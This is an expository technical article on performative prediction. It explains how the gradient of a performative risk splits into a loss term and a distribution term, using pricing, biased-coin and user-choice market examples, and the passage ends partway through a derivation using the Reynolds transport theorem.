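# Computing the gradient of a performative objective: the loss term, the distribution term, and when the second one vanishes

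## What a performative objective is and why its gradient is hard to compute

A performative objective is the average error of a predictive model on data that the model changes once it is in use. The economist Oskar Morgenstern raised the underlying concern in 1928, when he argued that any forecast published with enough authority would alter the economy it was meant to forecast. Machine learning researchers took up the problem much later, and *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) set out the definitions that most subsequent work uses. Improving such a model by small steps requires the gradient of the objective, which is hard to compute because it depends partly on how people will react to a model they have not yet encountered.

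### Loss, gradient and gradient descent

A model here is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters, written together as $\theta$. A loss function $\ell(z;\theta)$ measures how badly the model with parameters $\theta$ does on one data point $z$. For example, $z$ might be a loan applicant's finances and whether the applicant repaid. A common loss for a numerical prediction is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome. The expected loss, $\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}[\ell(z;\theta)]$, is the average loss over the distribution $D$ that the data come from. In practice we have only a sample from $D$, so we average over the sample.

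The gradient of the expected loss, written with the symbol $\nabla$, is a list of slopes, one for each parameter: how fast the expected loss rises when that parameter increases and the others stay put. Gradient descent takes a small step against the gradient, computes it again at the new place, and repeats:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t),$$

where $L$ is the objective and $\eta$ the step size. The procedure comes to rest where the gradient is zero. Such a place is called a stationary point, and it need not be the lowest point overall.

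In ordinary machine learning the gradient is cheap, for a reason that is easy to overlook. The distribution $D$ does not depend on $\theta$, so (under mild smoothness conditions) the gradient of the average is the average of the gradients:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}[\ell(z;\theta)] = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}[\nabla_\theta \ell(z;\theta)].$$

We can estimate the gradient of the expected loss by differentiating the loss at each point in a sample and averaging the results, provided the data distribution $D$ is fixed. When $D$ depends on $\theta$, this average generally does not estimate the gradient of the objective.

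### How a deployed model changes its own data

Lending is the standard example, and the data can shift in more than one way. Perdomo and colleagues describe a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, describe applicants who learn that the bank looks at how many credit lines they have open, and then open more to improve their chances.

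A retailer that sets prices with a model also changes its own data, because prices affect how much people buy and the retailer uses those purchases to set the next prices. ICLR Blogposts' *Performative Prediction made practical* uses this case as a teaching example, and we use a simplified version below.

People can also leave a service. *Learning from Streaming Data when Users Choose* (Su and Dean, 2024) studies markets such as music streaming, where each user goes to the service that suits them best and only that service receives their data. When one service updates its model, it changes which users come the next day, both to that service and to its competitors.

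### The distribution map and the two risks

Perdomo and colleagues capture all of this with the distribution map $\mathcal{D}(\cdot)$, which assigns to every choice of parameters $\theta$ the data distribution $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ that results from deploying them. The map has no memory, so deploying the same model at two different times has to produce the same distribution. It also leaves out the time people need to adjust, since $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ describes the state after everyone has settled. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, point out that traffic may settle within hours of a navigation system's new advice, while loan applicants may take years to work out what a bank rewards.

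The performative risk is the expected loss of a model on the data it produces:

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}[\ell(z;\theta)].$$

The parameters appear in it twice, once in the loss and once in the distribution. To vary the two roles separately, Perdomo and colleagues define the decoupled risk, the expected loss of parameters $\theta$ on data that other parameters $\theta'$ produced:

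$$\mathrm{DPR}(\theta',\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta')}[\ell(z;\theta)].$$

The first argument of $\mathrm{DPR}$ holds the parameters that shape the data, and the second holds the parameters being evaluated. (Izzo and colleagues reverse this order.) Setting $\theta'=\theta$ turns the decoupled risk into the performative risk, so $\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\mathrm{DPR}(\theta,\theta)$. If the decoupled risk is plotted as a surface with $\theta$ and $\theta'$ on the two horizontal axes, the performative risk is the height of the surface along the diagonal.

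Suppose the shop sells one product at a price of $\theta$ dollars, between 0 and 30, and average demand is $150-5\theta$ units a week. The shop wants to maximize revenue, so the loss is minus the price times the quantity sold. At 15 dollars it sells 75 units a week on average and takes in 1,125 dollars, so $\mathrm{PR}(15)=-1125$. If demand stayed the same, a price of 16 dollars would bring in 16 × 75 = 1,200 dollars, so $\mathrm{DPR}(15,16)=-1200$. But when the shop actually charges 16 dollars, average demand falls to 70 units and revenue to 1,120 dollars, so $\mathrm{PR}(16)=-1120$. Raising the price from 15 to 16 dollars therefore lowers the decoupled risk by 75 but raises the performative risk by 5.

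### Stable points and optimal points

There are two natural candidates for a good model in this setting. A performatively stable point is a set of parameters that is the best model for the data it produces:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{PS}} \in \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathrm{DPR}(\theta_{\mathrm{PS}},\theta).$$

A developer who deploys it, collects fresh data and retrains has no reason to change anything. A performatively optimal point minimises the performative risk itself:

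$$\theta_{\mathrm{PO}} \in \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathrm{DPR}(\theta,\theta).$$

The two can differ because the first minimisation varies only one argument of the decoupled risk, while the second varies both together. If the distribution map is constant, both equal the ordinary supervised learning solution.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the gap between the stable and optimal points with a biased coin. A feature $X$ is either $+1$ or $-1$, the model predicts heads with probability $\tfrac12+\theta X$, and the true probability of heads is $\tfrac12+\mu X+\varepsilon\theta X$, so the prediction shifts the coin's bias with strength $\varepsilon$. With squared loss, the stable point is $\mu/(1-\varepsilon)$ and the optimal point is $\mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$. If $\mu=\varepsilon=0.2$, the stable value is 0.25, where the prediction matches the true probability and the performative risk is 0.1875.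 The optimal value is about 0.333. There the model overshoots, since the true coefficient on $X$ is only about 0.267, but the risk is lower, about 0.1833, because the larger $\theta$ makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict, which outweighs the small error.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, use *learning* to mean lowering the loss on the current data and *steering* to mean moving the data to where a lower loss is possible. At a stable point, learning can't reduce the loss any further, but steering still might.

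The gap is small in the coin example but about as large as it can be in the shop. As long as the shop sells anything, last week's demand makes the highest permitted price look best, so every round of retraining sets the price to 30 dollars. Nobody buys at that price, so all prices then look equally good on the data. This makes 30 dollars the only stable point, with revenue of zero, compared with 1,125 dollars at the optimal price of 15 dollars. No real shopkeeper would do this, because shopkeepers know that higher prices drive customers away, but a procedure that only refits to recent data doesn't account for this. The same problem can occur without the shop's straight-line loss. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) constructs problems with a strongly convex (bowl-shaped) loss in which the only stable point *maximises* the performative risk.

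A stable point may not exist. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a problem whose distribution map jumps instead of varying smoothly. The optimal point is at ½, and there is no stable point. Such jumps are common in practice. They arise whenever someone acts on a threshold, as when doctors treat every patient whose predicted risk exceeds a set level.

### Data exist only for models already deployed

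A developer usually wants an optimal point, and the obvious way to look for one is gradient descent on the performative risk. But the developer lacks some of the information this requires. After deploying $\theta'$, the developer has a sample from $\mathcal{D}(\theta')$ and can work out how *any* model would do on it. In the picture of the square, one deployment shows the landscape along a single line, with $\theta'$ fixed and $\theta$ free, but not along the neighbouring lines that the diagonal also crosses. The shop charging 15 dollars can work out from its sales records that an extra dollar on the same 75 units would bring in 75 dollars more. To work out that the increase will lose it five customers, it needs sales records from other prices or an assumption about shoppers.

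Collecting more data does not help with this, because the limit is on how often a model can be deployed. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of a social media platform that gathers hundreds of thousands of data points a day but can deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year. The brute-force way to get a gradient is to change each parameter slightly in turn, deploy the model, and measure the change in average loss. At thirty deployments a year, a single gradient for a model with a thousand parameters (tiny by current standards) would take more than thirty years, even if people reacted to each deployment immediately.

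Researchers also can't look up how the data would change. A distribution map recorded from real deployments would cover only the models that someone tried, and Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no work that has collected one. Most experiments in the field use simulated reactions, often built on a real but static dataset. Researchers therefore have to infer how a parameter change affects the data, and how well they can do this depends on what they are willing to assume about how people react.

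### Changing features and changing services

Two kinds of reaction matter for what follows. In the first, people stay in the data but change their features, the measurements that make up their data point, as the applicant with the extra credit lines does. The usual model of this is strategic classification, in which each person weighs the benefit of a better decision against the effort and expense of changing, and picks the features that leave them best off. The shoppers also fit here if the quantity they buy counts as their data point.

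In the other kind of shift, people choose between services but do not themselves change. Narang, Dean and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice*, between shift that comes from manipulation and shift that comes from selection. In Su and Dean's basic version, the population is fixed and each user chooses, from several services, the one whose model has the lowest loss for them. The users of a service form its user group, and the users for whom two services tie form the group boundary. Suppose users are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1, two services sit at 0.2 and 0.6, and the loss is the squared distance to the service. The boundary is at 0.4. If the first service moves to 0.3, the boundary moves to 0.45 and 5% of all users switch services. Both services now have different data, although no user has moved along the line.

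One can score such a market by its total user loss, which is the loss users experience at the service they choose, averaged over the whole population. Su and Dean liken minimising this loss to the search for a performatively optimal point, since the models together determine which users each one serves. Gradient descent looks poorly suited to the problem because users near the boundary switch services outright instead of drifting, and each service observes only its own users.

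The questions from here on build on one another:

1. How does the gradient of the performative risk split into a loss term, with the data held fixed, and a distribution term, with the loss function held fixed?
2. How do moving boundaries between user groups enter that gradient?
3. Why do they add nothing to the gradient of the total user loss, and what does the proof need to assume?
4. In which cases does the distribution term not vanish?
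5. How can one estimate it then, from the few models one has deployed?
6. How can one check that a computed gradient is right?
7. Where does gradient descent end up if one leaves the distribution term out?

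## Splitting the gradient into a loss term and a distribution term

When the shop raised its price from 15 to 16 dollars, the risk rose by 5. The higher price alone lowered the risk by 75, so the fall in demand must have raised it by 80. The gradient of the performative risk splits in the same way, into a loss term for the effect of changing the loss on fixed data and a distribution term for the effect of changing the data under a fixed loss.

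### The chain rule on the decoupled risk

A small step $h$ in $\theta$ changes both arguments of the decoupled risk, and we can make the two changes one after the other:

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta+h)-\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\big[\mathrm{DPR}(\theta,\theta+h)-\mathrm{DPR}(\theta,\theta)\big]+\big[\mathrm{DPR}(\theta+h,\theta+h)-\mathrm{DPR}(\theta,\theta+h)\big].$$

For the shop, the first bracket is −75 and the second is +80. If we change the data first and the evaluated price second, we get +75 for the data and −70 for the price. The total is 5 either way, but the split depends on the order. This difference vanishes in the limit of small steps. For a price rise of $h$ dollars, each term differs by $5h^2$ between the two orders. Dividing by the step $h$ leaves $5h$, which goes to zero with $h$.

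In the limit this is the chain rule:

$$\nabla \mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\underbrace{\nabla_{\theta}\,\mathrm{DPR}(\theta',\theta)\big|_{\theta'=\theta}}_{\text{loss term}}+\underbrace{\nabla_{\theta'}\,\mathrm{DPR}(\theta',\theta)\big|_{\theta'=\theta}}_{\text{distribution term}}.$$

Each term is computed by differentiating the decoupled risk in one argument while the other is held fixed, and only then setting the two arguments equal. This rule holds wherever the decoupled risk is jointly differentiable in both arguments, for which continuous partial derivatives are sufficient. At the shop's optimal price of 15 dollars, the two terms are −75 and +75, so they cancel as expected.

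Names and notation vary between papers. Izzo and colleagues write the sum as $\nabla_1 L+\nabla_2 L$, with the loss term first. Dong, Zhang and Ratliff (2023), in *Approximate Regions of Attraction in Learning with Decision-Dependent Distributions*, call the distribution term the "performative perturbation" because they treat descent on the loss term alone as true gradient descent plus a disturbance. Izzo and colleagues use "performative gradient" for the whole sum, but Cyffers, Atif and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift*, use it for the distribution term only.

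The two terms also follow from the product rule, $(fg)'=f'g+fg'$, because an expected loss multiplies the loss at each data point by how common that point is and adds up the products. Dong and colleagues accordingly describe the decoupled risk as bilinear, meaning linear in the loss and linear in the distribution. Ordinary supervised learning has only the loss term, while reinforcement learning usually has only the distribution term, since an agent's parameters change which actions it takes but not the reward for a given action. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) surveys methods for estimating the distribution term, which also appears in option pricing and queueing theory. A performative objective has both terms, and these methods can also be used to estimate its distribution term.

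### Moving the derivative inside the expectation

Both terms are so far derivatives of averages. To estimate them from a sample we want averages of derivatives. For the loss term the data distribution is fixed, so the ordinary rule applies:

$$\text{loss term}=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}[\nabla_\theta \ell(z;\theta)].$$

The gradient can be moved inside the expectation if two standard conditions hold. The loss must be differentiable in the parameters for almost every data point, and a single function of $z$ with a finite average must exceed the size of $\nabla_\theta\ell$ for all parameters near $\theta$. The second condition prevents rare points with very large gradients from making this step invalid.

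The distribution term needs more work, because $\theta'$ sits in the distribution itself and there is nothing inside the expectation to differentiate yet. One remedy is to describe how common each data point is, which gives the density form. The other is to describe where each data point goes, which gives the moving-point form. (Compare measuring traffic by standing at fixed places along a road and counting cars with measuring it by following each car.)

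### The density form

Suppose $\mathcal{D}(\theta')$ has a density $p(z;\theta')$. For discrete data, read "probability" for density and replace the integrals with sums. The loss contains $\theta$ but not $\theta'$, so the derivative falls only on the density:

$$\nabla_{\theta'}\int \ell(z;\theta)\,p(z;\theta')\,dz=\int \ell(z;\theta)\,\nabla_{\theta'}p(z;\theta')\,dz.$$

The right-hand side is not yet an average over data, since $\nabla p$ is not a density. But the derivative of a logarithm gives $\nabla p = p\,\nabla\log p$, and substituting this puts the density back. Setting $\theta'=\theta$,

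$$\text{distribution term}=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\,s(z;\theta)\big],\qquad s(z;\theta)=\nabla_\theta\log p(z;\theta).$$

The quantity $s$ is the score. With a single parameter, it is positive at data points that become more common as the parameter increases and negative at those that become rarer. The distribution term is the expected product of the loss and the score. In reinforcement learning, the same identity is called REINFORCE.

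Izzo and colleagues brought this form to performative problems with one refinement. They write the density as $p(z;f(\theta))$, where $f(\theta)$ stands for the distribution's own parameters, such as the mean of a normal distribution. The score then has two factors:

$$s(z;\theta)=\Big(\frac{df}{d\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_w\log p(z;w)\Big|_{w=f(\theta)}.$$

Once we assume a family of distributions, the right-hand factor has a textbook formula. The left-hand factor measures how fast the mean shifts when the model changes, and the developer has to estimate it from more than one deployment.

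Interchanging the derivative and the integral again requires conditions. *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems* (Hamaguchi, Hikima and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the interchange is valid, that the density varies smoothly with its parameters, and that the set of possible data points is the same for all parameter values. It also assumes that the loss and the score grow no faster than a polynomial in the size of $z$, and that the data have enough finite moments to keep the averages finite. Normal, Poisson and log-normal data qualify under the usual restrictions on their parameters. The polynomial bound excludes losses that grow exponentially in the data.

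The requirement that the set of possible data points stay the same is easy to overlook. Let the data $z$ be uniform between 0 and $\theta$, and let the loss be $z$. The expected loss is $\theta/2$, so its slope is $1/2$. The density on the interval is $1/\theta$ and the score is $-1/\theta$, so the density form gives $(\theta/2)\times(-1/\theta)=-1/2$, which has the wrong sign. The formula omits the new data that appear at the right-hand edge as $\theta$ grows. These data contribute 1 to the slope, which a formula for moving regions has to include.

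*Gradient Estimation and Variance Reduction in Stochastic and Deterministic Models* (2024) points out that the density form never differentiates the loss with respect to the data. It therefore works even when the loss has jumps, such as a loss that is 1 for a wrong classification and 0 for a right one.

### The score has mean zero

Probabilities add up to 1 whatever the parameters are. Differentiating that fact gives

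$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}[s(z;\theta)]=\int \nabla_\theta\,p(z;\theta)\,dz=\nabla_\theta\int p(z;\theta)\,dz=\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

So for any number $c$ that doesn't depend on the data point,

$$\mathbb{E}[(\ell-c)\,s]=\mathbb{E}[\ell\,s]-c\,\mathbb{E}[s]=\mathbb{E}[\ell\,s].$$

Subtracting a constant from the loss doesn't change the distribution term, but it can make estimates from a sample less noisy. Hamaguchi and colleagues subtract the expected loss, which lets them write the distribution term as the covariance between the loss and the score. This covariance measures whether the data points that are becoming more common have a higher loss than the ones that are becoming rarer. If every data point has the same loss, the distribution term is zero, however much the data shift.

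For the distribution term to vanish, the loss only has to be constant across outcomes at the parameters where we evaluate the gradient. Dong and colleagues study an outcome that is 1 with probability $p(\theta)$ and 0 otherwise, where the model predicts $\theta$ and the loss is half the squared error. Differentiating their decoupled risk gives a distribution term of $\tfrac{1}{2}p'(\theta)(1-2\theta)$. If the model predicts 0.8, the loss is 0.02 when the outcome is 1 and 0.32 when it is 0, so shifting probability between the outcomes changes the expected loss considerably. If the model predicts ½, the loss is 0.125 for both outcomes, so the distribution term is zero even if the prediction strongly influences the outcome.

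Checking that the score has zero mean is also an easy way to test whether the density form applies. In the uniform example the score is $-1/\theta$ everywhere, so its mean can't be zero, and we can see that the derivation fails without considering the loss.

### The moving-point form

Cyffers and colleagues start from the data points instead. They write each one as $z=\varphi(u;\theta')$, where $u$ is a base point from a distribution that doesn't depend on the parameters, and $\varphi$ is the rule that moves it. For a loan applicant, $u$ could be the finances they would have had if the bank used no model at all. The decoupled risk becomes

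$$\mathrm{DPR}(\theta',\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{u}\big[\ell(\varphi(u;\theta');\theta)\big].$$

Now $\theta'$ sits inside the loss and the average runs over a fixed distribution, so the derivative can pass inside as it does in ordinary learning. The chain rule then gives their Theorem 1. With one parameter and one-dimensional data it reads

$$\text{distribution term}=\mathbb{E}_u\!\left[\frac{\partial \varphi(u;\theta)}{\partial\theta}\cdot\frac{\partial \ell(z;\theta)}{\partial z}\right],\qquad z=\varphi(u;\theta),$$

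which is the speed at which each data point moves, times the slope of the loss in the direction it moves. With several dimensions, a matrix of speeds multiplies the vector of slopes. Other authors call this the pathwise or reparameterization form. A constant loss has no slope in $z$, so here too it gives no distribution term.

This form doesn't use the density, which Cyffers and colleagues consider unrealistic to know in full. If everyone shifts by the same amount, the speed is the same for every point, and one only has to average the slope of the loss over the current data. For more complicated movements, one has to work back from each observed $z$ to its base point, which is why Cyffers and colleagues assume that $\varphi$ is invertible. However, $\varphi$ can be wrong about who moved where as long as it produces the right distribution for all parameters near $\theta$, because the distribution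 term depends only on $\mathcal{D}(\theta')$.

Izzo and colleagues switch to this form for regression, where the outcome $y$ changes in response to the model but the features $x$ do not. They can't fit a separate density of $y$ for each $x$ when each $x$ occurs only once in the data, so they instead assume that $y=\beta(\theta)^\top x+{}$noise and track how $y$ moves as the coefficients $\beta(\theta)$ change.

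*Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2015) gives a working rule for the moving-point form: the loss at the moving point must change continuously as the parameters change, though it may have kinks. If a loss is 1 above some threshold and 0 below it, its slope is zero everywhere except at the threshold, so the moving-point form gives zero. But if all the data drift upwards, the true expected loss rises, because data points keep crossing the threshold. Discrete data are also a problem, since a count of 4 can't slide to 3.9. *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation* (2026) addresses that problem.

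When both forms apply they give the same answer, and integration by parts shows why. Suppose all data points shift at speed $v$. The density shifts along with them, so $\partial p/\partial\theta=-v\,\partial p/\partial z$, and

$$\int \ell\,\frac{\partial p}{\partial\theta}\,dz=-v\int \ell\,\frac{\partial p}{\partial z}\,dz=v\int \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z}\,p\,dz.$$

The left side is the density form and the right side is the moving-point form. The last step assumes that $\ell p$ falls to zero at both ends and that neither $\ell$ nor $p$ jumps in between. Both failures above break this assumption, because $p$ jumps for the uniform data and $\ell$ jumps for the threshold loss.

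### The pricing example in full

Take a smaller shop, with average demand of $10-\theta$ units at a price of $\theta$ dollars, for prices up to 10. The units cost the shop nothing, so revenue is profit, and the loss is $\ell(z;\theta)=-\theta z$, where $z$ is the number of units sold. (Izzo and colleagues and Hamaguchi and colleagues both test their methods on versions of this problem with several goods.) The decoupled risk is

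$$\mathrm{DPR}(\theta',\theta)=-\theta\,(10-\theta').$$

Differentiating in $\theta$ gives $-(10-\theta')$, and differentiating in $\theta'$ gives $\theta$. Setting the two equal,

$$\text{loss term}=-(10-\theta),\qquad \text{distribution term}=+\theta,\qquad \nabla\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=2\theta-10.$$

As a check, the performative risk is $-\theta(10-\theta)=\theta^2-10\theta$, whose derivative is indeed $2\theta-10$.

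| Price | Loss term | Distribution term | Full gradient | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −8 | +2 | −6 | 16 |
| 5 | −5 | +5 | 0 | 25 |
| 6 | −4 | +6 | +2 | 24 |
| 8 | −2 | +8 | +6 | 16 |
| 10 | 0 | +10 | +10 | 0 |

Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so it raises the price when the gradient is negative. At 6 dollars the full gradient is +2, so the shop should lower its price, but the loss term is −4, and following it alone would raise the price. The two have opposite signs at every price between 5 and 10 dollars. The full gradient is zero at 5 dollars, where profit is 25 dollars. The loss term reaches zero only at 10 dollars, where the shop sells nothing and makes no profit.

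The first price is exactly twice the second. Izzo and colleagues find the same factor of two for the loss $\theta z$ whenever the mean of $z$ is a linear function of $\theta$ with nonzero slope and intercept. The factor arises because the loss term then contains the effect of $\theta$ on the mean once, while the full gradient contains it twice.

A loss term of zero is therefore not evidence that the model is good. Hamaguchi and colleagues build a two-parameter problem in which the distribution term is (1, 0.5) at the starting point but the loss term is exactly zero, so descent on the loss term alone never moves from that point.

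**Distribution term by the density form.** Suppose sales follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent purchases, with mean $\lambda=10-\theta$. The log-probability of selling $z$ units is $-\lambda+z\log\lambda-\log z!$, and its derivative in $\lambda$ is $(z-\lambda)/\lambda$. Since $\lambda$ falls by 1 for each extra dollar, the score is

$$s(z;\theta)=-\frac{z-\lambda}{\lambda}.$$

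Its mean is zero, as it should be. Multiplying by the loss and averaging,

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell s]=\frac{\theta}{\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}[z(z-\lambda)]=\frac{\theta}{\lambda}\,\mathrm{Var}(z)=\frac{\theta}{\lambda}\cdot\lambda=\theta,$$

because the variance of a Poisson distribution equals its mean. At 6 dollars $\lambda$ is 4. A week with 7 sales has a loss of −42 and a score of −0.75, and contributes 31.5. A week with 2 sales has a loss of −12 and a score of +0.5, and contributes −6. Over all possible weeks the average is 6.

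The moving-point form of the distribution term requires data points that change smoothly with the price. Counts can't do this, so we treat sales as a continuous quantity, $z=10-\theta+u$, where $u$ is mean-zero noise that doesn't depend on the price $\theta$. Each data point changes at rate −1 as the price rises, and the slope of the loss in $z$ is $-\theta$. The product is $\theta$ for every data point, so the distribution term at 6 dollars is again 6.

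This compares two different models of demand. To compare the two forms on the same model, let the noise $u$ be normal with variance $\sigma^2$. The score is then $-u/\sigma^2$, and the density form gives $\theta\,\mathbb{E}[zu]/\sigma^2=\theta$ as well. The Poisson model agrees with both only because the loss is linear in $z$, so only average demand matters. If the loss were $z^2$ instead, the distribution term at 6 dollars would be −9 under the Poisson model and −8 under additive noise, because the variance of a Poisson distribution falls with its mean.

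### Squared loss when the mean shifts linearly

In the pricing example the distribution term is positive at every price above zero. In other problems it vanishes at one particular point and nowhere else. Suppose a model predicts a number $\theta$, and the data are $z=a+b\theta+u$, with noise $u$ that has mean zero and doesn't depend on $\theta$. Write $m(\theta)=a+b\theta$ for the mean, and let the loss be $\tfrac12(z-\theta)^2$. The slope of the loss is $\theta-z$ in the parameter and $z-\theta$ in the data, and every data point moves at speed $b$. So

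$$\text{loss term}=\theta-m(\theta),\qquad \text{distribution term}=b\,\big(m(\theta)-\theta\big).$$

Cyffers and colleagues work out both forms for the version with $a=0$ and normal noise, in any number of dimensions. In one dimension the score is $bu/\sigma^2$. With $c=m(\theta)-\theta$, the density form is the average of $\tfrac12(u+c)^2\,bu/\sigma^2$. Only the cross term $bcu^2/\sigma^2$ has a nonzero average, which is $bc$, the same as above.

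The distribution term is $-b$ times the loss term, so it is zero wherever the loss term is zero. For $b\neq1$, the loss term is zero only at $\theta=a/(1-b)$, where the prediction equals the mean it produces. That point is performatively stable because the mean is the best prediction under squared loss. It is also performatively optimal because the performative risk is $\tfrac12(m(\theta)-\theta)^2$ plus a constant from the noise. With $a=2$ and $b=0.5$, the point is $\theta=4$. At $\theta=2$, the loss term is −1 and the distribution term is +0.5, so leaving out the distribution term doubles the gradient from −0.5 to −1.

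Even when the distribution term vanishes at the optimum, gradient descent may need it to get there, because the loss term alone can have the wrong sign. With $a=-4$ and $b=2$, the stable and optimal point is again 4. At $\theta=5$ the loss term is −1 and the distribution term is +2, so the full gradient is +1. A descent step along the full gradient moves $\theta$ back towards 4, while a step using only the loss term moves it further away.

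The result also depends on the noise staying the same as $\theta$ changes. The biased coin example from Perdomo and colleagues has squared loss and a mean that shifts linearly with $\theta$, but its stable and optimal points differ because the spread of a coin's outcomes changes with its bias. At the stable point, $\theta=0.25$, the loss term is zero and the distribution term is $-2\varepsilon\theta=-0.1$, which moves the optimal $\theta$ up to 0.333.

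## How moving boundaries between user groups enter the gradient

When users choose between services, a new model changes only which service some of them use, so the distribution term comes entirely from users at the group boundaries. To compute it, we need a rule for differentiating an integral over a region whose boundaries move.

### The user-choice market

Su and Dean consider $k$ services with models $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_k$, written together as $\Theta$. Users arrive one at a time from a fixed population with density $p(x)$. The vector $x$ holds everything about a user that affects the loss, which in a regression task means both the features and the outcome to be predicted. As before, each user goes to the service with the lowest loss $\ell(x,\theta_i)$. (A "user" can also be a single task, if one person sends different tasks to different services.)

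In symbols, the user group of service $i$ is

$$X_i(\Theta)=\{x:\ \ell(x,\theta_i)\le \ell(x,\theta_j)\ \text{for all } j\}.$$

Its share $a_i(\Theta)$ is the fraction of the population that belongs to the group. The distribution inside the group, $\mathcal{D}_i(\Theta)$, has density $p(x)/a_i(\Theta)$ on the group and zero elsewhere. The total user loss weights each service's average loss by its share:

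$$f(\Theta)=\sum_{i=1}^k a_i(\Theta)\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_i(\Theta)}[\ell(x,\theta_i)].$$

(Su and Dean write this as $f_{\mathrm{PR}}$, where PR stands for "perfect rationality" and not for performative risk.)

Both the share and the distribution inside the group depend on the models, so this looks awkward to differentiate. But the share cancels against the $1/a_i$ in the density, which leaves

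$$f(\Theta)=\sum_{i=1}^k\int_{X_i(\Theta)}\ell(x,\theta_i)\,p(x)\,dx=\int \min_i \ell(x,\theta_i)\;p(x)\,dx.$$

The density $p$ no longer depends on the models. In the sum, the parameters appear only in the loss and in the region of integration.

This objective differs from the usual one, which averages a single model's loss over the whole population. Suppose users are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the loss is the squared distance to the service. The best single position for everyone is 0.5, and if two services both sit there, the total user loss is about 0.083. If they sit at 0.3 and 0.7 instead, it falls to about 0.023, because users choose the closer service and each service covers only half of them. Either service alone would now give the whole population an average loss of about 0.123, which is worse than at 0.5.

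Users also make mistakes. Su and Dean therefore let each user pick a service uniformly at random with probability $\zeta$, and the best one with probability $1-\zeta$. The objective becomes

$$(1-\zeta)\,f(\Theta)+\zeta\cdot\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[\ell(x,\theta_i)].$$

The added part averages over the whole population whatever the models are, so it has no moving boundaries and the ordinary rule for gradients applies. We can set $\zeta=0$ for now and put the random users back at the end of the worked example.

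### The loss term and the distribution term in a market

To fit the market into the definitions of the earlier sections, let a data point be a pair $(x,i)$: a user together with the service they chose. Deploying models $\Theta'$ determines the pairs, and the decoupled risk evaluates other models $\Theta$ on them:

$$\mathrm{DPR}(\Theta',\Theta)=\sum_{i=1}^k\int_{X_i(\Theta')}\ell(x,\theta_i)\,p(x)\,dx.$$

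$\Theta'$ determines which users go to each service, and $\Theta$ determines each service's loss on its users. The distribution term is therefore the derivative when we hold the losses fixed and move only the regions $X_i(\Theta')$.

Neither the density form nor the moving-point form is reliable for this derivative. The density of the pair $(x,i)$ is $p(x)$ if user $x$ belongs to group $i$ and zero if not. A small change in $\Theta'$ doesn't change this density for any user away from a boundary, so the score is zero for almost everyone, and the density form gives zero for every loss. This can't be right in general, because an artificial loss that is 1 for the users of service 1 and 0 for all others has expected value $a_1$, the share of users in service 1, which changes when the boundary moves.

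Checking that the score has mean zero does not catch this error, because the score is zero nearly everywhere and so has mean zero. Passing the check is necessary for the density form to be valid, but not sufficient. The check failed for the data uniform between 0 and $\theta$ because probability appeared at one edge without leaving through another. In the market, every user who leaves one group joins another, so the probabilities add up to 1 even if we ignore the switchers.

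The moving-point form has the opposite problem. A single user's $x$ stays fixed while the label $i$ jumps from one service to another, and the jump has no speed to put into the formula.

### Differentiating an integral over a moving region

In one dimension the rule we need is Leibniz's rule. Let a region run from $\alpha(\theta)$ to $\beta(\theta)$, and let $g(x,\theta)$ be the quantity we integrate over it. Then

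$$\frac{d}{d\theta}\int_{\alpha(\theta)}^{\beta(\theta)}g(x,\theta)\,dx=\underbrace{\int_{\alpha(\theta)}^{\beta(\theta)}\frac{\partial g}{\partial\theta}\,dx}_{\text{interior part}}+\underbrace{g(\beta,\theta)\,\beta'(\theta)-g(\alpha,\theta)\,\alpha'(\theta)}_{\text{edge part}}.$$

The edge part comes from the thin strips that the region gains or loses as its edges move. If $\theta$ rises by a small $h$, the right-hand edge moves by about $\beta'(\theta)h$ and adds a strip of that width, on which $g$ is close to its value at the edge. The strip adds about $g(\beta,\theta)\,\beta'(\theta)\,h$ to the integral, with an error of order $h^2$ that disappears when we divide by $h$ and let $h$ go to zero. The left-hand edge has a minus sign because the region shrinks when that edge moves to the right.

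For data uniform between 0 and $\theta$ with loss $z$, the edge part is the loss at the edge, $\theta$, times the density there, $1/\theta$, times the edge's speed, 1. The product is 1, which is the contribution that the density form left out.

In several dimensions the edge is a curve or a surface, and different points on it can move at different speeds. The Reynolds transport theorem, which comes from fluid mechanics, adds up their contributions:

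$$\frac{d}{dt}\int_{\Omega(t)}g(x,t)\,dx=\int_{\Omega(t)}\frac{\partial g}{\partial t}\,dx+\int_{\partial\Omega(t)}g(x,t)\;v_n(x)\,dS.$$

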